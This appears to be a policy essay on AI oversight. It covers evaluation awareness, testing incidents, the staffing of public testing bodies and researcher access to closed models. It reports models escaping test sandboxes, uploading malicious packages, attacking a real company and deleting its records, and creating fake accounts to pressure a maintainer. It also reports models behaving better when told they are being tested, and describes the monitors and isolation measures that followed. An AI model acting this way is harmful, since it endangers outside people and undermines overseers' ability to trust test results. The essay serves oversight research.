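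That figure shows that the model considered whether it was being tested, but not that it concluded it was or behaved differently as a result. It also comes from a single test. More importantly, it lacks a comparison with ordinary use. If the model wondered about tests in 90% of ordinary sessions too, it could hardly tell the two apart, and test results might still be a fair guide to its usual behavior. If it did so in only 5% of ordinary sessions, its suspicions would be accurate, and it could behave differently when they arose.

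In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which used interpretability tools to look for evaluation awareness inside the model. In 43% of the transcripts, the audit linked this awareness to a particular choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

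Experiments give mixed results on how models change their behaviour when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a scenario that tempts a model to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when one added line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but such a large change from one sentence is a reason not to trust a single test score.

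OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the other direction. Their 2026 paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. A false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. This may fit peralice's result, since the line that affected Fable 5.2 mentioned what the benchmark measured.

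Tests can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. To find out which, somebody has to compare test results with the model's behavior in real use, as OpenAI has started to do. Only the developer of a closed model has records of its real use, so outside testers need access to those records as well as to the model. Reading the model's chain of thought is not enough, because a model can recognize a test without saying so, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.

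### Changes after the test

A test result applies to one version of a model, with particular tools and instructions. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It wrote its observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November. By then, it had completed a broader study of Anthropic's research with much more internal information, and it referred readers to that study. The earlier observations may not fit the released version exactly.

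A developer can also make a tested model more dangerous without changing its weights. A model that could only answer questions during a test might later get a web browser, a company's email account and permission to work unattended for days. Small edits to the instructions can matter too, since METR thinks the wording of a task affects how often a model cheats. Customers who fine-tune a closed model through its API may accidentally weaken its refusals, and an update can introduce faults, as OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did in 2025.

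Repeating a full test after every change would take too long, since developers may update a model faster than testers can finish. It would be better to run a short check after minor updates and a full test when the model gains powerful tools or clearly better abilities. Testers would also have to state exactly which version and settings they tested.

When testers find a new fault in a closed model, the developer can correct the model, retest it and search its records for earlier cases. With open weights, the developer can only warn users and offer a corrected version. Each fine-tuned copy is also a new model that may never have been tested.

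However, open weights let far more people look for faults, and go on looking for years with methods that did not exist at release. Testers can also be sure that people can still run the version they test, whereas a closed model may change or disappear before anyone repeats a test. Research by Goodfire and AISI, which bharadwaj summarises, made use of this by comparing two versions of the OLMo model that differed only in some additional training. It found that newer open-weight models more often mention that they are being tested, and that this makes them look safer in tests than they are.

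### Tests that reached real systems

Testing can also cause harm directly. To measure a model's hacking ability, testers switch off its cyber safeguards and give it a goal that rewards persistence. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got into Hugging Face's systems during testing. The models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

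Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents from tests run with an outside partner, Irregular, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It disclosed a fourth on 9 September.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. |
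| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

The same partner had built all the tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts stated which systems were off limits.

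Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident. The company found it while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In its own incident, by contrast, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. If those runs were among the 122, the other models together did so in one of 79 runs.

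In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) reported that the incident caused no real-world harm.

### What the incidents revealed about earlier tests

Anthropic had not predicted any of this from its tests before release. Based on those tests, it had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. It later acknowledged that it had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. By the time it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low".

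Anthropic at first treated its three incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had trusted those statements too much. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

AISI's investigators reached a similar view of their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it would say, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is good advice, because a model that attacks whenever it can persuade itself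 that nothing is real is also dangerous outside tests.

Newer models did better in Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the results may not carry over to real systems. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

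### Safer test environments

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and briefly its own. Before resuming, it added a system that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to more strongly isolated environments and asked outside testers to follow new rules:

- By default, cyber tests have no internet access, and testers verify this before each evaluation.
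- Before testing, the model tries to break out of its environment under close supervision, so that people can repair any weakness.
- Testers confirm that the task has a permitted solution, because models that cannot succeed within the rules tend to look elsewhere.
- Prompts state the limits as instructions. "Do not access the internet" is safer than "you have no internet access", which may be untrue.
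- A monitor watches each run and stops it if the model goes beyond the limits.

AISI had already seen the danger of an impossible task in another cyber test, which a mistake had made unsolvable. A model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems, but the attempt failed and did no damage. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

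The incidents show a risk of sharing oversight. Every outside cyber tester needs a model with reduced safeguards and somewhere to run it, so each additional tester adds another place where isolation can fail. Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Publishing the weights would not solve this, since anyone could then run the same kind of test without following any rules.

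Safer tests may also be less realistic. A model without internet access may fail at attacks it could carry out in real life. Instructions about what is off limits may reveal what a test is measuring, and Hsu and Arnesen found that this can change the results. Testers could check for this effect by running the same exercise in a sealed environment with and without the stated limits, then publish both results. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

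## Oversight bodies without enough technical capacity

Searching transcripts for cheating, retesting repaired safeguards and keeping dangerous tests isolated all require skilled staff, and few public bodies have many of them. Without them, a body can still receive documents, hold meetings and publish conclusions, but it will learn little beyond what the developer chooses to tell it.

### What a competent body needs

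| Resource | What testers use it for | What tends to happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | Designing tests, reading transcripts, finding weak steps in a developer's argument | Reviewers check that each required document exists, whatever it contains |
| Computing power | Running and fine-tuning models, repeating experiments | The body relies on the developer's own results |
| Secure premises and systems | Handling models without safeguards, and classified knowledge | Developers refuse deeper access, or a model gets out during a test |
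| Private test material | Asking questions the model has not seen in training | A good score may only reflect preparation |
| Time | Building new tests, repeating failed runs, checking the final version | The report comes after the release, or covers an older version |
| Standing to be heard | Getting a finding to somebody who can act on it | Nobody uses the finding |

Outsiders can't easily tell when an oversight body lacks specialists, because its reports look much the same either way. If a developer writes that its model scored below the danger threshold in biology, a reviewer who knows no biology can confirm that the report has a biology chapter and that the score is low enough. A specialist would ask whether the tested version had refused questions it could have answered. A reviewer working through a checklist would almost certainly have missed the miscounted survey answer that METR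 caught in Anthropic's February risk report.

Some specialists also need security clearance. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Not every job requires vetting, but ordinary Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the stricter Developed Vetting usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from California to London could therefore start work on jailbreaks quickly but might wait years to see classified material about weapons.

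Private test questions become less useful as developers see them, so someone has to keep writing new ones. In July 2026 CAISI's parent agency, NIST, announced a platform that supplies exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

Public bodies can get computing power from the developers, but doing so takes away some of their independence. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), Britain is spending £100 million on an AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from AISI, and the lab will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. This support is a modest concern because the lab's job is to detect biological threats, but it would be a serious one if the lab had to judge those two companies' models.

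Even a well-staffed institute needs the chance to check a developer's repairs, which AISI lacked with GPT-5.5.

### Budgets and headcounts

In July 2026 Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. Congress supplied $10 million of that as CAISI's regular budget, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The rest is half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

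Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put CAISI's $10 million budget at about an eighth of AISI's. The two comparisons roughly agree and imply that AISI has $80 million to $90 million a year, or about £60 million to £67 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

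In October the British government announced another £120 million for AISI. If this were spread over four years, it would add £30 million (about $40 million) a year, four times what Congress gives CAISI.

| Body | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Less than a third of AISI's |
| AISI, United Kingdom | About $80–90 million a year, before the October increase | More than three times CAISI's |
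| AI Office, European Union | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | Small |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9 million to set it up, announced in 2025 | Small |

The EU figure covers more than technical oversight, since the AI Office also drafts guidance, supports European AI companies and coordinates policy. Only one of its units specialises in the safety of the most capable models, and many of its staff are lawyers, economists and policy officials.

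Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count bodies like AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Most governments therefore have no testers of their own and depend on what other countries publish.

### How many testers the work requires

Suppose developers release 20 major models a year. A public body gives each one 20 business days, the EU Code's benchmark for most evaluations, and assigns six people to each area of risk, such as biology or hacking. These are assumptions for illustration:

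20 models × 20 days × 6 people = 2,400 person-days per risk area

One person works about 220 days a year, so each risk area needs about 11 full-time staff. Four areas need about 44.

Under these assumptions, each model takes 120 person-days per risk area. That is not excessive, given that METR spent roughly 140 person-days at Anthropic studying only how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

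The total is probably too low because it leaves out management, security, testing updates to existing models and inventing new tests. If this work took half of all staff time, the body would need about 88 people. Releases also bunch together. Each model occupies 24 testers for a month, so four models arriving in the same month would need 96 testers.

CAISI's budget is too small for that. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads (another assumption), $10 million would pay for 40 people and no computing. If half went on computing and equipment, the rest would pay for 20 people, enough for fewer than two of the four risk areas. The temporary loan raises that to 30. On the same assumptions, AISI could pay for 160 to 180 people. It also has other work, including research grants to outsiders that it puts at more than £15 million, but it could plausibly cover the four areas.

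The calculation excludes the experts from other agencies who join some of CAISI's tests. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it can test many models, but it could hardly have given each of them 20 days in four risk areas.

### Good testers whom nobody has to hear

CAISI also has little influence, a problem that more staff would not solve. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led alignment work on models at OpenAI.

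CAISI also seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome mainly to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. The government may therefore have had the technical evidence that seemed to be missing from the affair, but nobody was obliged to use it.

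AISI cannot give orders either, but ministers listen to it. On 29 November 2026, its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they called this highly uncertain. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He then set out four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification and using AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies.

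AISI deserves only part of the credit, since Burnham said the principles also came out of conversations with the companies and other leaders. They are also only principles so far, so a company that disagrees with AISI about a model can still release it.

Oversight bodies' lack of technical capacity is the central complaint of *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The report attributes AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, but neither guarantees that AISI will see a model before release or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee lists ten gaps in British oversight, including the lack of any power to halt deployment and weak safeguards for irreversible releases.

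The EU has such powers, but it will need qualified staff to use them. If the Commission opens formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, its staff will have to judge technical explanations from companies that know far more about their own models than the staff do. Outside experts can help, but the Commission still needs employees who can tell whether the experts are right.

### Leaders, pay and movement to the companies

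CAISI lost two directors in four months. The White House removed Collin Burns in April, and his replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it still had no permanent leader.

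In October the administration also planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the president's science and cybersecurity directors. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

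Some critics told the Associated Press that officials might now alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the unit more prominence and money. Both could be right. The events of June suggest that distance from the White House gave the testers little influence. But Cairncross was also one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, as Gizmodo noted, so officials may listen to the testers more in private even as the public learns less about their findings.

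AISI has also changed leaders. It appointed an interim director from the British intelligence service GCHQ in September 2025 and had two directors by November 2026. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, had become vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Leung was already advising the prime minister on AI, and appointments like this keep technical people close to government decisions.

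Both institutes pay less than the companies they test. Kratsios told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical talent anyway. Early access to unreleased models probably helps, since few other public employers can offer it. If so, the United States threatened AISI's recruitment as well as its tests when it asked companies in September to withhold models from the institute.

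People with the skills to test AI models have often worked for a developer, or may do so later. CAISI's staff is strong partly because Christiano worked at OpenAI, yet Burns's time at Anthropic appears to have counted against him. A government that excludes everyone who has worked for a developer will struggle to find testers.

Moves from public bodies to AI developers can also create conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to the AI minister, the MP Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford step aside from particular decisions. ARIA does not test models for the government, but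 the question applies even more strongly to bodies that do, because a tester who hopes to join a developer has a reason to test its models less strictly.

### Larger budgets and tours of duty

Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He conceded that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. Transformer also reports that House rules kept the bill from exceeding $20 million.

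Under the staffing assumptions above, with half the money spent on computing, $20 million would pay for 40 people and $100 million for 200. The smaller sum would nearly cover basic tests of 20 models in four risk areas. The larger sum would also allow CAISI to develop new tests, examine foreign models and supervise private auditors, so it is reasonable if Congress wants CAISI to do all of that. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, because an authorisation only permits spending. The bill also caps how many "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

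OpenAI has also called for more money and support for CAISI. This is welcome, but a better-funded CAISI would place little burden on OpenAI as long as no company has to obey it.

Kratsios suggested that experts could come to the government for "tours of duty". Short appointments would bring in people who know how current models work but would never accept a civil service career. However, staff would constantly turn over. If someone on a two-year appointment spent six months getting clearance and learning the job, a quarter of their time would pass before they began useful work. Temporary experts therefore need a permanent team to join, and they should not test models from a company they came from or expect to return to. A waiting period before they rejoin a developer would reduce the conflict of interest but make the job harder to fill.

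### Sharing tests between countries

Testing the same model in several countries takes up the time of scarce experts. If five institutes each tested the same 20 models in four risk areas, they would need about 220 people in total, or 44 each. If they divided the models and shared the results, each would need about nine.

Every government would then have to trust tests it had not run. CAISI and AISI already have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, but the White House still asked companies to keep new models from AISI. The international network of institutes also found that differences in method can change the scores. A sensible compromise would be to divide the routine tests among institutes and have two of them examine the most dangerous capabilities independently.

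Published methods and software also help, and countries can use them for free. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted AISI's evaluation tools. But a tool is less useful than a finished report to a country with no institute, because someone still has to run the tool. CAISI's pause in publishing does the most harm to governments and companies that have no one to do this.

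### Letting AI do some of the testing

Some of the work is already too large to do by hand. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents like those of the summer. A person who spent one minute on each, for eight hours a day and 220 days a year, would need more than 4,500 years. A public body checking such a search has to use software for most of it. AI systems can also run tests overnight, try variations of an attack and draft new questions.

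AI-assisted evaluation is therefore a good remedy for a shortage of labour, but people with sound judgement must still decide what counts as dangerous and notice when the grading is less reliable, as it was for some languages in the network's tests. A grader from the same developer as the tested model might also share that model's blind spots. Testers can hide known examples of bad behaviour among the transcripts and count how many the grader finds. If it finds 90 of 100, they can estimate that it misses about a tenth of the bad behaviour that resembles those examples.

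### Private auditors and the Boeing precedent

Governments can also have private auditors do the testing, as the licensing bills in Congress would. They then need fewer testers of their own, but they must be able to tell a good audit from a bad one. American aviation shows how a regulator can lose that ability.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees worked under this arrangement, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised them.

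Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. During development, Boeing made the system much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight, although it relied on a single sensor. Key FAA engineers did not learn how much the system had changed, and the agency left much of the assessment to Boeing. False sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

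An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, investigated the certification in 2019. It found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. A regulator that delegates has to recognise which parts of a design are new and dangerous so that it can review those itself. Engineers learn to recognise them largely by doing the technical work, and the FAA had delegated much of that work.

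Unlike Boeing's delegates, licensed AI auditors would not be the developer's employees, although the developer would still choose and pay them. The FAA could also refuse to certify an aircraft and could ground it, while CAISI has no comparable power over AI models. And the FAA had decades of experience and agreed standards for how often a system may fail. AI regulators have neither, so they could come to depend on auditors without ever having known how to do the work themselves.

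Governments sometimes do the testing themselves. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, which US government researchers crash into walls before publishing the data.

In December 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say over which of their employees do the work it delegates. For AI, a regulator could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests. Retesting four of the 20 models in all four risk areas would take 1,920 person-days, or about nine full-time staff, which even CAISI's present budget could cover. Those staff would have to be as skilled as the auditors they check, and neither the auditors nor the developers should know in advance which four models will be retested.

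## Research access and shared control without open weights

Developers have tried harder to replace open weights for safety testing than for research or for giving people outside the large companies some control over AI. A tester usually needs one model for a few weeks and knows what to look for, while a researcher may need the same model for years to pursue a question that nobody commissioned. Other researchers also have to be able to repeat the work.

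### What each kind of study needs

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, looked for the least access that would still let outsiders do useful safety research. They analysed 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers. The table is based on their findings, but its examples are invented.

| Kind of study | Example question | Access it needs |
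|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How often does the model give wrong medical advice? | Automated prompting, preferably of several related models |
| Alignment | If training makes a model honest about one subject, is it honest about others? | Fine-tuning, sometimes towards an objective the researcher writes, and details of the original training |
| Robustness | Which small changes to a prompt make the model fail? | Token probabilities, gradients and fine-tuning |
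| Interpretability | Which internal computation produces a refusal? | Reading and changing activations and weights |
| Replication | Does a published result hold up? | The same version of the model, years later |

Of the 66 papers, 32 studied models that the researchers' own organisation had built, 22 studied open models, six used only an API and six combined several kinds of access. Five of the 15 evaluation papers used only an API, but none of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability did. Academics depended most on open models, and ten of their 18 papers studied only those.

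These counts probably understate how much outsiders need open weights. Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and added papers that cited them. They also stopped collecting in April 2023, before Llama 2 came out. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much larger count that covers all research on language technology. It found that just over half of the papers published since 2023 used an open-weight model. Nearly half used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and some used both.

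*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviews 258 papers that needed model weights and 137 that used closed models, and sorts the work into eight uses. Five are impossible without weights, including compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware and merging two models into one. Fine-tuning and examining internals mostly require weights, and prompting is the only use that doesn't require them. In 129 of the closed-model papers, researchers prompted the models. In the other eight, which came from a separate search, they fine-tuned them through OpenAI's API. These results reflect what companies allowed at the time, so a better interface could let researchers do more with closed models.

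An interface that only returns text also limits what researchers can validly conclude. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues point out that one good answer is enough to prove a system can do something, but explaining why it can is much harder. There may be hidden instructions, filters, a web search or a second model behind the interface, and the researcher cannot tell which of them produced the answer. Bucknall and Trager mention a researcher who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned after publishing that the developer had not trained it that way.

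Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models, by which they mean systems that give out only text, cannot support any research on internal mechanisms. Their conclusion does not rule out doing such research through the deeper interfaces that Shevlane and others have proposed.

Closed models also change and disappear. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's performance at recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available, so nobody can investigate why. Dong and colleagues found that, of the papers that used closed models from the three big developers, 72% relied on at least one version that its developer had since marked for retirement, and 34% on one that it had already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from these developers had been shut down. Only 14% of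 the mentions of closed models gave the exact version, so even a researcher with access to old models would often not know which one to run.

Researchers' loss of access to old models looks fairly easy to fix. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Developers could also let researchers run the old models, perhaps through a public archive, though someone would have to pay for the computing. The added risk would usually be small, because open models tend to catch up with a closed one within a year.

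Bucknall and Trager propose a "research API" that would keep old model versions available, show token probabilities, allow fine-tuning and include information on how the developer trained each model. It would also offer families of models that differ in one respect, such as size, so that researchers could isolate the effect of that difference. This access would support evaluation and much alignment research. Interpretability research needs access to model internals, which Bucknall and Trager would give only to more trusted researchers.

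### What developers offered in 2026

The main public programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic fund researchers' use of the companies' ordinary products. OpenAI has a Researcher Access Program, and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a similar one. OpenAI (2026) also announced a Safety Fellowship, but The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that fellows get no access to the company's internal systems.

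| Programme | What researchers get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year | Public models only; OpenAI reviews applications every three months; its usage policies still apply |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Usually $1,000 in API credits | Public models only; no fine-tuning; its usage policy still applies; Anthropic gives no reasons for rejections |
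| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | A stipend, computing resources, API credits and mentoring, from September 2026 to February 2027 | No access to internal systems |

How much testing $1,000 pays for depends on the study. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists early-2025 prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a benchmark of 5,000 questions, with 1,000 tokens in each question and each answer, costs $90 to run, so the grant would pay for 11 runs. One attempt at a long task by an agent that reads 5 million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $18, so the grant would pay for only about 55 attempts.

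Funding does not help researchers who need a kind of access that the developer does not offer. OpenAI's list of topics includes how models work "mechanistically", but its credits apply only to models that outsiders can use through the API. A researcher trying to trace a mechanism in one of OpenAI's closed models would learn little from sending more prompts.

Access to fine-tuning is shrinking. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organisations that had not used it before. Existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027, according to a company notice that a customer quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The service was never a full substitute for weights, because Miller and colleagues report that researchers could upload at most 512 megabytes of data, adjust a few settings and see three measures of progress. But all eight papers in their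 sample that fine-tuned a closed model used OpenAI's service.

Safeguards also get in the way of some research. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from about June 2026, predicted that they would not be a major obstacle, but several researchers disagreed in the comments. One wrote that cyber filters had become a "huge issue" for work on controlling AI agents. A strategy researcher said that Claude Fable 5 often blocked requests to review documents. These are anecdotes from the model's first days, but they are consistent with Anthropic's access rules, which do not exempt researchers in its programme from its usage policy. Researchers who need an exemption must either already work closely with an Anthropic employee who can request one, or apply to the company's jailbreak bounty programme.

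### Independence by permission

A rule like that favours people who know someone at the company. It also encourages outsiders to choose subjects that an employee would want to work on. Honest research can still be skewed this way, because a company can influence which questions people ask without changing any results.

The best-documented example comes from social media. Before the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected politics. An independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, watched more than 500 hours of the project's meetings. He described the arrangement in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

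The academics had strong protections. They took no money from Meta, controlled the design of the studies and had the final say on interpretation. Wagner judged the work rigorous and trustworthy. But Meta paid for the research and kept the raw data, and it could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It would not let the academics test their own changes to the platform, so they could study Facebook as it was but not whether a different design would do less harm.

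Meta also had data that the academics did not know to ask for. One team requested data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using a different form of such data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

The order of publication may have mattered most. Meta's researchers suggested finishing the experiments first, which was reasonable because the experiments were quicker to analyse. But they also told Wagner that the experiments were probably the least likely to find large effects. The first four papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation, while more than a dozen others were unfinished. Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission", and wrote that this "is not independent at all",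 in a commentary quoted by Times Higher Education.

That verdict is fair to the research as a whole but a little harsh on the individual studies, since the academics learned things that no outsider could have learned otherwise. AI developers have the same kind of influence. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, found that developers act as gatekeepers and can favour research that suits their priorities or threatens their business less. For example, a developer might support a study of how its model refuses dangerous requests but turn down a study of whether the model steers users towards the company's other products.

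Relying on open weights also biases research, because researchers study the models they can afford to run. In Dong and colleagues' survey, the median open model had 8 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to study how models keep track of labels such as x and y in a conversation, but the open models of 2023 did this too poorly to be worth examining. Researchers using open weights don't, however, have to submit their questions to a company for approval.

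### An independent body to decide on access

Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board separate from the developer's own research, or an outside organisation serving several developers, could rule on each application. Harrington and Vermeulen want policymakers to create an independently mediated access programme. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, go further, proposing that national safety institutes or similar bodies, instead of developers, decide who may use which models. In their scheme, which nobody has tried, anyone could download simple models for learning, while only vetted organisations could use the most capable ones, through interfaces that record what they do.

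Human genetics has had committees of this kind for years. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps genetic and medical data from research volunteers in a database called dbGaP. A scientist applies for access by describing the planned study, and an official at the scientist's institution co-signs the application. A committee of government staff then checks whether the study fits what the volunteers agreed to. Approval lasts a year, and users who want to continue must report on their work.

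The institution that collected the data decides on general limits in advance but does not rule on each applicant. AI developers could do the same. A developer would state which kinds of access could expose its weights or trade secrets, and the committee would decide whether a given study stayed within those limits. The developer could then protect its property without choosing which questions researchers study.

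The comparison is less encouraging in other respects. NIH can require many scientists to share data because it funds their research, while no AI developer depends on an access committee for money. The genetics committees also only check whether a use matches a consent form. An AI committee would have to judge whether a fine-tuning experiment could reveal how to remove safeguards, so it would need the same scarce experts as the testing institutes.

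Whoever appoints the committee will influence its decisions. A developer that picks the members can pick friendly ones. A government can exclude people for political reasons, and in 2025 NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from its restricted data. Anthropic's grants for scientists also exclude applicants from China, Russia and Iran, according to The Decoder. It would be better for research funders, universities, regulators and developers to each appoint some members, with none appointing a majority. National restrictions would still apply, because a committee has to obey the law of the country where it is based.

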